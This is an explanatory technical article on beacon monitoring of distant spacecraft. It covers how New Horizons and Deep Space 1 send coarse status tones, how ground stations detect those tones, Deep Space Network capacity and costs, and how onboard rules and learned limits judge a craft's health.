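# Beacon monitoring: overseeing distant vehicles that report only a coarse status

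## Why distant vehicles are watched through so little data

Beacon monitoring is a way of overseeing a distant vehicle with very little communication. The vehicle checks its own health and routinely sends one of a few status signals, ranging from "all is well" to "urgent". Operators collect detailed measurements only at long intervals or when the signal shows they are needed. Engineers developed the method for space probes, where contact is slow and expensive.

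NASA's New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, shows how little data operators may receive from a distant vehicle. On 23 June 2026 flight controllers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland confirmed that the probe, 9.5 billion kilometres away, had woken from 321 days of hibernation, its longest spell yet. According to NASA (2026), operators send no commands to the probe and fetch no data from it while it hibernates. Three instruments recorded charged particles and dust throughout, but the recordings stayed on board. The operators received only one status signal a week, about 46 in all, and Alice Bowman, who manages the mission's operations, said every one was "green", meaning all was well.

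### Telemetry and its limits

The usual alternative to beacon monitoring is telemetry, the digital data a vehicle sends to its operators. It includes science data and measurements of the vehicle's own state, which are called engineering telemetry. On Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in October 1998 to test new technologies, including beacon monitoring, the engineering telemetry included battery currents, solar-panel temperatures and the pressure in the hydrazine tank.

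Operators receive telemetry during a tracking pass, a booked period in which a ground antenna listens to one spacecraft. They also use the pass to send commands and measure the craft's position. Between passes, the craft carries out commands stored on board. *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*, by Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, describes the traditional routine for deep-space missions as downloading data every day or several times a week. Engineers then spent a lot of time on the data, which usually showed a craft working normally.

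Those uneventful readings were still useful. Swartwout and Kitts, two Stanford engineers who were building a small satellite, point out in their 1996 paper *A Beacon Monitoring System* that routine analysis often lets operators forecast an emergency and prevent it. For example, if a battery holds slightly less charge each week, the trend is alarming even though no single reading is.

Distance limits how much telemetry a mission can have. A radio signal spreads as it travels, so the power an antenna collects falls with the square of the distance, and a weaker signal carries fewer bits per second. A stronger transmitter would help, but electrical power on a spacecraft is scarce. On Deep Space 1, transmitting took power away from the ion engine, so the team sent even the status signal only at set times.

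Spacecraft at the edge of the solar system can send home very little data. The Pluto craft that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) were designing in the mid-1990s had a transmitter of about one watt and would have sent between 150 and 450 bits per second from Pluto. At the higher rate, an eight-hour pass would return about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. Plans for the Pluto mission and a similar one to Jupiter's moon Europa therefore allowed for sending home only about 5% of the engineering data, according to *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, the report by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues on the Deep Space 1 trial.

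Distance also delays communication. The signal confirming that New Horizons had woken up took 8 hours and 52 minutes to reach Earth, so sending a question from the ground and receiving the answer would have taken nearly 18 hours.

### Forty spacecraft on one network

The other limit is antenna capacity on the ground. Nearly all of NASA's deep-space traffic goes through the Deep Space Network, which has antenna sites in California, Spain and Australia. *A Demand Access System for Deep Space Operations* (Sanchez Net, Richards and colleagues, 2023) gives a count of about 40 spacecraft on 14 antennas, the largest fleet the network had ever supported. A new 34-metre dish at Goldstone, the California site, began work on 3 August 2026 (Space Daily, *More than 40 spacecraft rely on NASA’s three Deep Space Network complexes*, 2026), but a larger one was still out of service. In April, Whitfield's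 *Inside the Deep Space Network* (2026) reported that one of the largest dishes had been offline since September 2025. This is Goldstone's 70-metre antenna, and JPL's *DSN Assets and Capabilities* (2026) lists its estimated delivery date as May 2028.

Fourteen antennas working around the clock would give 2,352 antenna-hours a week, or about 59 hours for each of 40 spacecraft. But antennas need maintenance, each can hear only what is above its horizon, and some spacecraft use far more time than others. According to the NASA inspector general's *Revitalizing the Deep Space Network to Support NASA’s Growing Space Exploration Program*, Voyager 1 alone needs five antennas, soon to be six. Artemis I, the uncrewed Moon flight of 2022, used more than 900 antenna-hours in 25 days, the equivalent of one and a half antennas running continuously. One dish can sometimes listen to several craft at once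 if they lie close together in the sky, but Mars is about the only place where that helps much.

NASA OIG's 2023 audit found that demand for the Deep Space Network at times exceeded supply by as much as 40%. Over five years, missions received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer tracking hours than they had requested. (One antenna running non-stop for a year provides 8,760.) New Horizons was among the missions that went short. Physics Today's *The Deep Space Network overburdened and underfunded* cites the audit for a figure of 50% excess demand by the 2030s, while the inspector general's own article gives a forecast of tenfold growth in demand by early 2030. The two figures are unlikely to measure the same thing. The tenfold figure may refer to data volume and the 50% to antenna hours, in which case the second matters more to a mission trying to book a pass.

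Booking is also slow. Spacecraft with people aboard come first. The network has no priority list for the rest, and mission managers negotiate the schedule with one another months ahead. The system has little slack for surprises. In July 2026, a month after Madrid's antennas picked up New Horizons' wake-up signal, wildfires forced the site's evacuation, as Spaceflight Now's *Critical NASA Deep Space ground station in Spain evacuated due to wildfires* (2026) reported.

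Cost, like scarcity, is a reason to collect less data. Sherwood and colleagues cite NASA's accounting rules, which made new missions pay for their own tracking, as a major reason to look for a cheaper method. Based on the Deep Space 1 team's cost table, an eight-hour telemetry pass cost about $4,900 at the time, not counting the salaries of the people who read the results.

### Looking after itself between passes

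Help is hours away at best and often days, so a deep-space craft has to handle some faults alone, using onboard software called fault protection. This software consists of monitors, which watch the measurements for faults, and responses, which act on them. If radiation flips a bit in a device, for instance, the response may be simply to reset the device and carry on. Monitors can be fairly elaborate, and those on Deep Space 1 could check several values against one another before identifying the fault.

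When a craft cannot correct a fault itself, it enters safe mode, a minimal, stable state in which it waits for instructions. Stanford's satellite SAPPHIRE, for example, shuts off its instruments, drops to low power and accepts commands only from one privileged operator. Low battery voltage or an unexpected processor restart triggers safe mode, and SAPPHIRE stays in it until operators bring it out, even if every reading has returned to normal. Safe mode protects the craft but interrupts its work. On Deep Space 1, where it was called standby mode, it stopped the ion engine, which could be off for only a few weeks in total before the probe would miss its target asteroid. With one telemetry pass a week, the team might not find out for up to a week that the engine had stopped.

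Hibernation also leaves most systems off, but it is planned and not a response to a fault. It suits long cruises, when a probe has little to do except travel. New Horizons woke in June on commands that controllers had loaded the previous July, before hibernation began. Hibernation saves staff time and antenna hours. But unless the craft has some way to report faults that uses few resources, nobody has a reason to be listening when one occurs.

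### The idea of 1995

Beacon monitoring came out of a budget problem. In the early 1990s JPL wanted to send the first mission to Pluto. In *Exploration of Pluto*, Staehle, Carraway and colleagues treated cost as the main driver of the design and mission operations as one of the things to cut. The flight would take about ten years, nearly all of it cruise, and under the traditional routine a team would have spent those years paying for antenna time and reading telemetry from a healthy spacecraft.

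At a 1995 symposium on reducing the cost of spacecraft ground systems, E. Jay Wyatt and John Carraway of JPL presented an alternative in which the vehicle requests contact when it needs it. In the plan for the Pluto craft, the antenna would point at Earth throughout the cruise and the transmitter would broadcast one of three tones, meaning that all was well, that data was ready to collect, or that a serious problem needed immediate attention. A tone is much easier to detect than telemetry, so smaller stations, such as those at universities, could do the routine listening, and the big antennas would be used only after the craft requested contact. By the time of Deep Space 1 there were four tones. JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, a page for the general public, gives their meanings as no contact needed, contact within a month, contact within a week, and a red alert.

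DeCoste and colleagues, including Wyatt, who later led the Deep Space 1 trial, argue that the tone should be seen as a command from the spacecraft to the ground, not as "just a little bit of telemetry". They warn that anyone who sees it as telemetry will soon argue that a little more would be better. The distinction is somewhat strained, since operators plainly do take a green signal as news about the craft's health, but it explains why there are so few messages. Swartwout and Kitts reasoned in the same way when they chose the messages for their satellite, counting the different things that people on the ground might need to do rather than the different states the satellite might be in.

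Work on the idea has continued beyond its first budget. In 2023, Sanchez Net and colleagues, again including Wyatt, proposed that the Deep Space Network reserve blocks of antenna time and assign them, 30 minutes to two hours ahead, to whichever spacecraft had sent a request. They compare the arrangement to a paging system.

### What moves on board

Beacon monitoring requires the vehicle to take over three jobs that people on the ground used to do. It assesses its own health by comparing measurements with limits and rules that engineers supplied. It chooses a status based on how long the matter can wait. It also selects which data to keep, because it cannot store every measurement taken since the last contact or send them all down in a single pass.

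If a battery begins to run warm, judging health means recognising that the temperature is wrong for what the craft is doing at that moment. Choosing a status means deciding whether engineers should look at the problem within the month or immediately. Selecting data means saving detailed battery readings from around the time of the trouble, along with readings from anything else that might explain it. Each job can fail separately. The software might notice the warm battery but rank it too low, or rank it correctly but save readings from the wrong sensors. Failing to notice the problem is worse than either, because the status then stays at "all is well" and the software doesn't mark data from those hours as worth saving.

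Swartwout and Kitts argued early on that detection on board has to be better than what sufficed on the ground, because a beacon leaves people less telemetry to analyse. On the ground, an engineer with the full stream of data could step in when the automatic checks fell short. Swartwout and Kitts also worried that engineers who no longer read the data would lose their feel for how the craft behaves, and that an emergency signal after months of quiet would put them under stress just when they need good judgement.

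DeCoste and colleagues reply that the tone should be compared with no contact at all, not with daily telemetry, because tight budgets were already stretching the gaps between passes. A cheap tone in the middle of a gap gives operators some information when they would otherwise have had none. On Deep Space 1 it could have cut the time to notice a stopped engine from a week or more to a few days. This is a good answer when the gap would have existed anyway, but a weaker one when a mission uses the tone to justify giving up telemetry passes, and fewer passes were the aim from the beginning. For those missions one has to ask which facts about the vehicle used to reach a person and now reach only the onboard software.

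## How a status tone is sent and detected

A spacecraft's radio signal starts as the carrier, a steady wave that holds no information. Deep Space 1's main transmitter used a carrier of about 8.4 gigahertz (billion cycles a second). To send telemetry, a craft varies the carrier in step with a stream of bits. To send a status tone, it varies the carrier at a fixed rate that indicates the status. Deep Space 1 used four rates, 20, 25, 30 and 35 kilohertz (thousand cycles a second), in order from "all is well" to "urgent". One transmitter could not send a tone and telemetry at once, but the craft had a second transmitter on a higher frequency and could use one for each.

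The rhythm came from a square wave, which flips between two values. One value shifted the carrier's phase (its position within the cycle) forward by a quarter of a cycle, and the other shifted it back by a quarter. Each flip moved the phase by half a cycle, which turned the carrier upside down. The carrier spent equal time upright and inverted, so the two halves cancelled and no power remained at the carrier's own frequency.

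The power went into lines on either side of the carrier frequency instead. A square wave is a sum of sine waves at its own frequency, three times that frequency, five times and so on, and the first holds 8/π², or 81%, of the power. With a 20-kilohertz square wave, about 40% of the power was in a line 20 kilohertz above the carrier frequency and another 40% in a line 20 kilohertz below it. The detector on the ground did not use the weaker lines further out. It identified the message from the distance between the two strong lines, which ranged from 40 kilohertz for the lowest tone to 70 for the highest. That distance stayed the same even when the carrier was off its expected frequency, as it usually was.

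### Finding the lines in the noise

Engineers measure a signal's strength relative to noise by its signal-to-noise density, the signal's total power divided by the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. They give it in decibel-hertz (dB-Hz), a logarithmic scale. At 0 dB-Hz the signal is as strong as the noise in one hertz of bandwidth, at 10 dB-Hz it is ten times as strong, and at 20 dB-Hz it is a hundred times as strong. Deep Space 1's designers wanted to detect a tone reliably at 0 dB-Hz after listening for 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes).

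In *A New Approach in Spacecraft Monitoring*, Sue, Wyatt and colleagues describe the method they chose before the launch. The detector cuts the received signal into pieces, say one second long, and computes a Fourier transform of each. This gives the power at every frequency, in steps of one hertz.

If noise puts an average of 1 unit of power into each frequency step, each of the two lines adds about 0.4 units at 0 dB-Hz. The noise in a single step varies from second to second by about as much as its average, so the lines can't be picked out in one transform. The detector therefore adds the power at the two frequencies where a pair of lines would lie and averages the sum over many transforms. The random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of transforms. After 1,000 transforms it is about 32 times smaller, and in an ideal receiver the combined power of the two lines would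 be about 18 times the typical remaining fluctuation.

This procedure adds power and discards phase. If the phase were predictable, a single transform could cover all 1,000 seconds and concentrate each line in a frequency step a thousandth of a hertz wide, with a thousandth of the noise. Without phase, listening 100 times longer allows detection of a signal only ten times weaker, instead of the 100 times weaker possible with phase.

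Four detectors work in parallel, one for each spacing between the lines. The software compares the strongest of the four results with a threshold. It outputs that detector's message if the result is above the threshold, and "no signal" if it is below.

The threshold is necessary because one of the four results is always the strongest, even when the craft is sending nothing. Engineers set it by choosing a false-alarm probability, the chance that noise alone will cross it. They allowed for the carrier to be anywhere in a band of about 2 kilohertz, so each detector has roughly 2,000 places to check, and the four together have about 8,000. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%, noise in any one place must cross the threshold only about once in 800,000 tries. A higher threshold gives fewer false tones but misses more faint real ones. Sue and colleagues left each mission to choose the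 balance.

Before launch, the Deep Space 1 team demonstrated the detector on simulated tones at 7 dB-Hz, about five times the power of the design goal. According to DeCoste and colleagues, it needed 10 seconds of signal, with a false-alarm probability of 0.01. At that probability, a mission that listened once a week to a craft that had stopped transmitting would falsely detect a tone about once every two years.

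The test was easier than the design goal, but the two are roughly consistent. By the square-root rule, listening for 1,000 seconds instead of 10 should reveal a signal ten times weaker than the one in the test. That weaker signal has half the power of the one in the design goal, which leaves a factor of two to cover losses. The largest loss probably comes from the transmitter's unsteady frequency.

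### Frequency drift

A transmitter derives its frequency from an oscillator, usually a vibrating crystal, and a crystal's frequency changes with temperature. Sue and colleagues assumed that low-cost missions would carry a cheap oscillator without temperature control. When they measured one on a spare radio from the Galileo mission to Jupiter, its signal drifted by up to 0.05 hertz a second. At that rate, the line moves 50 hertz in 1,000 seconds, so simply averaging the transforms over that time would smear it across 50 one-hertz steps.

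The detector corrects for frequency drift by trying a range of rates. For each rate, it shifts every transform by the amount the line should have moved, averages them, and keeps the best result. Some loss remains, which Sue and colleagues put at about 1 decibel, or a fifth of the signal's power, over 100 one-second transforms.

Deep Space 1's tone could drift by more than 6 hertz a second after the spacecraft turned to photograph a series of navigation targets, because the turns changed the temperature of its oscillator. At that rate, the tone crosses six frequency steps during a one-second transform and leaves only about a sixth of its power in each. Shifting whole transforms cannot correct this smearing, because it happens within each one. The tone would also cross the whole 2-kilohertz band in under six minutes, a third of the time needed for a detection at the design goal. A strong tone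 might still be detected, but a faint one would not.

The easiest remedy was to wait for the temperature to settle, which Deep Space 1's radio engineers found took about four hours after a photography session. DeCoste and colleagues recommended scheduling faint tones after that. The delay matters little for a craft that reports once or twice a week. The starting frequency was also much further from the prediction in flight than expected, and staff had to correct for it by hand. For automatic detection, DeCoste and colleagues advised recording a band at least three times as wide, unless the frequency could be predicted better, perhaps from the oscillator's temperature.

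### New Horizons' steadier tone

New Horizons has a much more stable oscillator than Deep Space 1. DeBoy, Haskins and colleagues, in *The RF Telecommunications System for the New Horizons Mission to Pluto*, describe a crystal in a small oven that holds its temperature steady to within a few thousandths of a degree. The target for its long-term drift was less than one part in 100 billion a day, or about 0.08 hertz at 8.4 gigahertz. Deep Space 1's signal could drift 75 times as far in one second. New Horizons' motion still shifts the frequency received on Earth, but navigators can predict most of that shift.

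The mission carried this oscillator because it needed a very stable frequency to measure how Pluto's atmosphere bent a radio signal from Earth, and the tone benefited too. The rest of the tone system also added almost no cost. The card that prepares telemetry for transmission has a register that sets the data rate, and in beacon mode the same register sets the frequency of a square wave. The frequency is six times the selected data rate, because the craft's error-correcting code sends six symbols for every bit. A register setting of 99, for example, produces a tone of exactly 25 kilohertz.

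The Deep Space 1 and New Horizons designs both use four tone frequencies. For New Horizons, the detectors at the Deep Space Network set this limit, but the spacecraft can put its tone on either of two carrier frequencies, which gives it eight settings. Deep Space 1 could signal four degrees of urgency. With eight settings, New Horizons can also signal something about what has gone wrong.

### Two bits where theory allows 1,440

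JPL's *Deep Space Network Services Catalog* (2015) gives about 18 dB-Hz as the level below which normal telemetry fails. The table lists this with the other levels in this section.

| Signal-to-noise density | Signal power relative to noise in one hertz | What works at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB-Hz | 1 | Design goal for a tone, with 1,000 seconds of listening |
| 5 dB-Hz | 3 | Weakest tone the network's 2015 service covers, with up to 1,000 seconds |
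| 7 dB-Hz | 5 | Deep Space 1's ground test, with 10 seconds |
| 15 dB-Hz | 32 | Reception that tracks phase, with a cheap oscillator |
| 18 dB-Hz | 63 | Normal telemetry |

Telemetry therefore needs about 20 times the power of the weakest tone in the network's service. At a distance where telemetry needs a 34-metre dish, an antenna with a twentieth of the collecting area, about 8 metres across, can detect the tone. Sue and colleagues considered antennas of this size for a new set of small listening stations.

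A tone is nonetheless a very inefficient way to use a radio signal. Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem gives the highest rate at which bits can be sent reliably through noise. For a signal of power P, noise density N₀ and bandwidth B, that rate is B × log₂(1 + P/(N₀B)), which approaches (P/N₀)/ln 2, or about 1.44 × P/N₀, as the bandwidth grows. At 0 dB-Hz, P/N₀ is 1, so the limit is 1.44 bits a second. That is about 1,440 bits in 1,000 seconds, enough for 180 characters of text. Choosing one of four tones conveys two bits in the same time, about 1/720 of the limit.

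Much of the shortfall comes from the oscillator. An ordinary telemetry receiver follows the phase of the signal with a circuit called a tracking loop. Sue and colleagues estimated that with a cheap oscillator, the loop would need a bandwidth of about 2 hertz, and therefore a signal of about 15 dB-Hz. Making full use of 1,000 seconds of signal would take a loop with a bandwidth of 0.001 hertz, which could not keep up with the wandering phase. So at 0 dB-Hz, the only practical choice was between a two-bit status and no data. Even New Horizons' slowest telemetry, 6.36 bits a second, is more than four times faster than Shannon's limit allows at 0 dB-Hz.

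Smaller losses add to this. The detector ignores the 19% of the power that lies in the outer lines. It also uses some of the signal energy to find the lines among thousands of possible positions and drift rates before it can tell which message they carry.

Designers kept the number of messages small mostly by choice, and only partly because of physical limits. The same receiver design could have distinguished more than four tones. With 1,024 tones, each detection would convey ten bits, and by a rough calculation the detection threshold would have to rise by only about a fifth to offset the extra chances of mistaking noise for a signal. The receiver would need a wider band and 256 times as many detectors. The designers of New Horizons had even less reason to stop at eight settings, because its oscillator is steady enough that a receiver could, in principle, follow the signal's phase for about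 a minute at a time.

### Treating the tone as a request

That choice followed from the principle that a tone is a request to the ground, which Sue and colleagues' plan for handling a tone illustrates. Suppose a craft sends the tone for "contact me within a week". A computer on the ground detects it and asks the Deep Space Network for an eight-hour pass on a 34-metre antenna. The scheduler finds a slot, say, five days later. The craft gets no acknowledgement, so it keeps sending the same tone every day. On the fifth day a station sends a command, timed so that the telemetry arrives as the pass begins. The craft stops other work if necessary and transmits its data. Engineers study the data and then send a command to reset the tone to "all is well".

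No one has to interpret anything until the telemetry arrives, because the tone reports one of four degrees of urgency and the computer needs only a rule for each. If the tone reported a battery's temperature instead, someone on the ground would have to judge whether the temperature was worrying. The plan also limited the craft to one change of message an hour, so that a station had time to detect each one, but an urgent message could go out at once.

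The scheme's weak point is that the request has to reach someone who can act on it. On Deep Space 1, the detector's result went out by e-mail or pager, and staff would have had to book the follow-up pass by hand. DeCoste and colleagues thought a full system should notify the team members on a list one by one until someone confirmed receipt.

### The network's beacon tone service

The Deep Space Network has offered tone detection as a standard service for more than 20 years, and the service is listed in Tai (2003), *Deep Space Mission System (DSMS) Services Catalog*. According to the more detailed 2015 catalogue, the network detects up to four tones and passes the result to the mission, which has to interpret it. The weakest signal the service covers is 5 dB-Hz, about three times the power that Deep Space 1's designers aimed to detect.

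Missions must book tone passes in advance, as they do for telemetry. A tone pass includes 40 to 60 minutes of listening, though detecting even the faintest tone takes less than 17 minutes. Setting up and clearing the station takes another 20 minutes, compared with an hour for an ordinary telemetry pass. The minimum charge is one hour. In 2010 prices, a 34-metre antenna cost $1,057 an hour for a mission making one contact a week. A one-hour tone pass therefore cost $1,057, and a telemetry pass with eight hours of listening cost $9,513.

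The formula also raises the hourly rate with each extra contact in a week. For a mission that already had a weekly telemetry pass, adding a tone would have raised the total from $9,513 to about $11,630, so the tone would in effect have cost twice as much as it did alone. Tones thus saved money when they replaced telemetry passes, but were less economical when added between them.

These savings may be only nominal, because according to JPL the fee is an accounting figure that NASA's own missions do not pay. That may help explain why few NASA missions use tones. Malphrus, Pham and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Space Station 17* that the service had been running for over a decade "but with very limited use", and they name only New Horizons as a user.

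The service was still in use in 2026, when New Horizons sent weekly tones through to June. Its current terms are less clear. NASA's *Space Communications and Navigation (SCaN) Mission Operations and Communications Services (MOCS)* (2023), a guide for mission planners that runs to November 2028, reserves the Deep Space Network for craft more than 2 million kilometres from Earth. NASA's own projects can use the network, but commercial operators and other government agencies must negotiate with headquarters. The guide's first edition, from 2016, had a separate section on the cost of tone monitoring. Later editions reorganised the cost information, so a mission planning to use tones today would need to ask the network for a price.

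A 21-metre antenna at Morehead State University in Kentucky, an affiliated station outside the network's three main sites, may offer a cheaper arrangement. It turns faster than the big dishes, and Malphrus and colleagues expect it to be able to check several spacecraft an hour. By 2023 engineers had installed the tone equipment there but had not yet approved it for routine use.

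## How the vehicle judges its own health and picks a status

Before a craft can send a tone, its software must reduce many measurements to one message. Deep Space 1's beacon software watched 76 measurements, including 35 temperatures and 22 from the power system, and could check them once a second. The checks were simple because engineers had already put most of the judgement into limits and tables, and the software only had to work out which ones applied.

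### Four degrees of urgency

The Deep Space 1 team named its four messages nominal, interesting, important and urgent. DeCoste and colleagues give examples for the three that signal a need for contact.

| Message | What it means for operators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | All is well, and nobody needs to fetch engineering telemetry | None needed |
| Interesting | Something unusual has happened; make contact when convenient | A device reset that cleared a radiation error |
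| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the craft's condition may worsen or critical data may be lost | Memory nearly full; failure of a non-critical part |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the craft cannot recover alone; make contact immediately | Failure of the power distribution unit or the star tracker; a jam in the mount that steers the ion engine |

The vehicle chooses a message based on how long an event can wait, so unrelated events can share a tone. "Important" covers both a nearly full memory, which is not a fault but will cause data loss if nobody empties it, and a broken non-critical part, which may be harmless today and cause trouble later.

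### From a battery sensor to a tone

The following example uses made-up battery temperatures to show how Deep Space 1's software got from a reading to a message. Suppose a battery sensor reads 24 °C while the craft is cruising. The software collects the reading along with the other engineering data and computes the minimum, maximum, average and rate of change of recent values. Engineers can set limits on these results too, so a battery that is still cool but warming quickly can also raise an alarm.

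Next, the software determines what the craft is doing. Deep Space 1 had five activities: cruising, sending data to Earth, thrusting with the ion engine, manoeuvring and standby. Only one could apply at a time, and each had its own alarm limits. The battery's upper limit might be 20 °C in cruise and 28 °C during a manoeuvre, when the craft turns and sunlight falls on different parts of it. A reading of 24 °C would then break the limit in cruise but not during a manoeuvre. The software could also skip a measurement during some activities. Sherwood and colleagues point out that readings from the ion engine may not matter when the craft is using its small thrusters.

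If the software misidentifies the vehicle's current activity, it applies the wrong limits. The Deep Space 1 team at first defined a manoeuvre as only the time when the thrusters were firing. This definition left out the turns before and after, when temperatures also shift, and caused some of the false alarms in flight until the team widened it in September 1999.

A single high reading may be noise, so the software waits to see whether the violation lasts for a set time, called the persistence. Deep Space 1 had one persistence setting for all 76 measurements, which was awkward because a battery warms over minutes while a short circuit can change a current within a second. Shortening the wait to catch a short circuit sooner lets more noise through. The craft's engineers asked for a separate setting for each check, and the beacon team planned to add it in the next version.

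If the battery stays above its limit for long enough, the software opens an episode, the record of an out-of-limits period, and looks up in a table how urgent that kind of violation is. If the rating is "important", the software changes the beacon tone from 20 to 30 kilohertz. Once a ground station detects the new tone, the team knows that it has limited time to make contact, but not that the problem is in a battery.

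### Limits and ratings

People set the battery's limits, the waiting time and the rating. DeCoste and colleagues wanted the engineers responsible for each part of the craft to set that part's limits, since they knew best how it behaved, and also expected that engineers who had helped to set up the software would be more willing to use it in a crisis.

In practice the team struggled to get limits that varied by activity. Engineers generally supplied a single set and asked the team to use it throughout. Alarms on the ground customarily worked this way, with limits that allowed for the worst case a measurement could normally reach. With a single limit of 28 °C, wide enough for manoeuvres, the 24-degree battery in cruise would have been judged healthy.

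Stanford's SAPPHIRE satellite had context-dependent limits too. Swartwout and Kitts give the example of its battery, which should be discharging when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, so a reading that would be normal in sunlight is suspicious there. The software also checked measurements against one another. The current from any one solar panel can lie anywhere between zero and its maximum, but the satellite's shape prevents the Sun from lighting every panel at once. If all the panels read near their maximum, something is wrong, even though each reading is within its own limits.

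Operators can change an event's rating during a mission by sending up a new lookup table. According to Sherwood and colleagues, the team might treat a device reset as "urgent" early in the flight, when nobody expects it or fully understands its consequences. Months later, after several harmless resets, the same event might only be "important" or "interesting". Mission teams also set, and can revise, how quickly staff must respond to each tone. Interpreting a log of tones therefore requires a record of which table was on board at the time, because a fall in the number of urgent tones might mean that the craft was working better or only that engineers had changed the ratings.

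### Two separate routes on Deep Space 1

In the original design, Deep Space 1's fault protection triggered the tones directly. JPL separated the two when it redesigned the flight software about 18 months before launch. After that, standby mode was supposed to set the tone to "urgent", and the beacon software's own limit checks set it to "interesting" or "important".

The urgent route never operated. Sherwood and colleagues, writing early in the mission, describe it as if it worked, but DeCoste and colleagues state in the final report that the software was on board and the team never enabled it. So only the simpler limit checks chose tones automatically in flight.

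Keeping the beacon software separate from fault protection let the beacon team choose which sensors to watch. But DeCoste and colleagues advised future missions to integrate the two systems completely, mainly because fault protection's more elaborate monitors made it much better at identifying faults. For the warm battery, such a monitor might check whether the battery was charging and whether its heater was on, while the beacon software could only compare the temperature with a high and a low limit.

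They also wanted the status and the saved data to be based on the same diagnosis. If fault protection acts on a fault that the beacon software has not detected, the beacon software may not save the data engineers need to understand the fault. On Deep Space 1, the beacon software monitored one summary value from fault protection, but this connected the two only weakly. Fault protection also kept the highest and lowest values of each sensor it tracked, whereas the beacon software kept these only for sensors that crossed a limit.

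With integration, a mistake in one rule would affect both the craft's response and its status. SAPPHIRE's design reduced this risk for processor restarts. Its software set the beacon to "abnormal" when a measurement crossed a limit, and to "critical" when a few especially serious violations, such as low battery voltage, made the satellite enter safe mode. But if the processor restarted, the start-up code itself set the beacon to "emergency", so no rule had to recognise what had caused the restart. Swartwout and Kitts separated "emergency" from "critical" because a restart also wipes the satellite's clock, stored commands and mission data, so operators have to recover it differently.

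### New Horizons' rules

On New Horizons, the same system responds to faults and sets the status. *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, by Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, describes software on the main command computer that continually evaluates a list of rules. Each rule is a formula that can use any measurement on the craft, and it triggers when the formula has been true a required number of times within a given period. For example, a rule might trigger if the fuel tank is below 5 °C, its lowest permitted temperature, on 50 of 60 successive checks. A single normal reading does not restart the count. Engineers can set these numbers separately for each rule, whereas Deep Space 1 had only one persistence setting.

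When a rule triggers, it runs one or more stored sets of commands. These can correct the fault, set a beacon tone, put the craft into safe mode, or switch other rules on and off. New Horizons launched with 126 rules and 132 sets of commands. By 2023 it had about 170 rules, according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft: Past Performance, Future Potential* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023). The computer has room for 512 rules.

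The software can calculate the limits its rules use. The fuel tank holds hydrazine and helium, which pushes the hydrazine out to the thrusters. A leak lowers the tank's pressure, but so does cooling. If the tank cools from 20 to 14 °C, its absolute temperature falls from 293 to 287 kelvin, and the pressure drops by about 2% with no leak. A fixed pressure limit would have to be loose enough to allow for this. The software instead calculates the helium's volume and compares it with an earlier value. It uses the ideal gas law, under which a fixed amount of gas has a volume proportional to its absolute temperature divided by its pressure. Cooling lowers temperature and pressure in proportion, so the calculated volume stays the same. If hydrazine leaks out, the helium expands and the calculated volume rises.

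The response can also depend on the phase of the mission. For most of the flight, a critical fault sends New Horizons into safe mode. During the Pluto flyby, the craft would instead have tried to fix the fault and continue observing, because signals took hours to arrive and there was only one chance to take the measurements. The craft also enters safe mode if operators have not loaded the next set of commands in time.

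After a serious fault, New Horizons normally enters a safe mode in which it points its antenna at Earth and sends telemetry at 10 bits a second, so operators get some data straight away. If the ground cannot establish contact in that mode, perhaps because the star trackers have failed or the onboard data on Earth's position is corrupt, the craft points its antenna at the Sun and sends a red beacon. The signal can still reach Earth because Earth is never more than about 2 degrees from the Sun as seen from Pluto's distance, and the craft's medium-sized antenna can reach Earth from up to 4 degrees off. According to Science@NASA's *Tones from Deep Space* (2007), one of New Horizons' eight tones means all is well and the other seven are calls for help of differing urgency.

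### What the rules can check during hibernation

The rules depend on measurements, many of which are unavailable during hibernation. New Horizons spins while it hibernates, which keeps its antenna pointing steadily without any control. The guidance computer, star trackers, gyroscopes and Sun sensors can therefore be off. The backup command computer can also be off, as can the transmitter between tones. The main command computer keeps running, along with the electronics that report on the power supply and small units that collect temperatures and voltages around the craft.

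Hersman and colleagues explain that the craft loses so little heat that its internal temperature closely follows the power its electronics use. Excess power draw by a unit should therefore show up in the temperature measurements as well as the current measurements.

Other checks probably lapse. The power budget that Hersman and colleagues give for spinning flight without active control allots no power to the fuel tank's pressure gauge, and the software cannot calculate leaks without a pressure reading. The craft could switch the gauge on briefly for a check, but the budget does not show whether it does. A gyroscope that breaks while it is off gives no reading, so operators would find out only when they switched it on, perhaps at the yearly checkout. Bowman (2023) writes in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* that a command sequence for hibernation can last up to a year,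 and counts a fault as detectable only if the craft carries code to handle it.

### Limits learned from normal data

Writing good limits by hand takes a lot of work, and the limits go out of date as a craft ages or moves away from the Sun. Deep Space 1 tested an alternative called ELMER (Envelope Learning and Monitoring using Error Relaxation), developed by Dennis DeCoste of JPL. ELMER learns from normal data how each sensor's reading relates to the others. It then predicts a band for each sensor, which moves as the other readings change, and raises an alarm when a reading leaves its band.

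DeCoste (2000), in *Learning Envelopes for Fault Detection and State Summarization*, gives the formulas for a sensor that measured the temperature of a charging battery. If A and B are the readings of two other battery temperature sensors at the same moment, the band is:

- High bound = 1.86 + 0.393A + 0.433B
- Low bound = −3.28 + 0.719A + 0.377B

When A and B are both 10 degrees, the charging sensor should read between 7.7 and 10.1. When they are both 5 degrees, it should read between 2.2 and 6.0. A reading of 9 is therefore normal in the first case and an alarm in the second, so a fixed limit on the reading could not be right in both.

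Ordinary statistical fitting predicts an average, and a common way to turn this into a band is to allow two standard deviations on each side. About 5% of normal readings fall outside such a band, so checking 76 sensors every second would produce about four false alarms a second. Errors in spacecraft data are also often lopsided, for instance because control systems hold a value near a set point.

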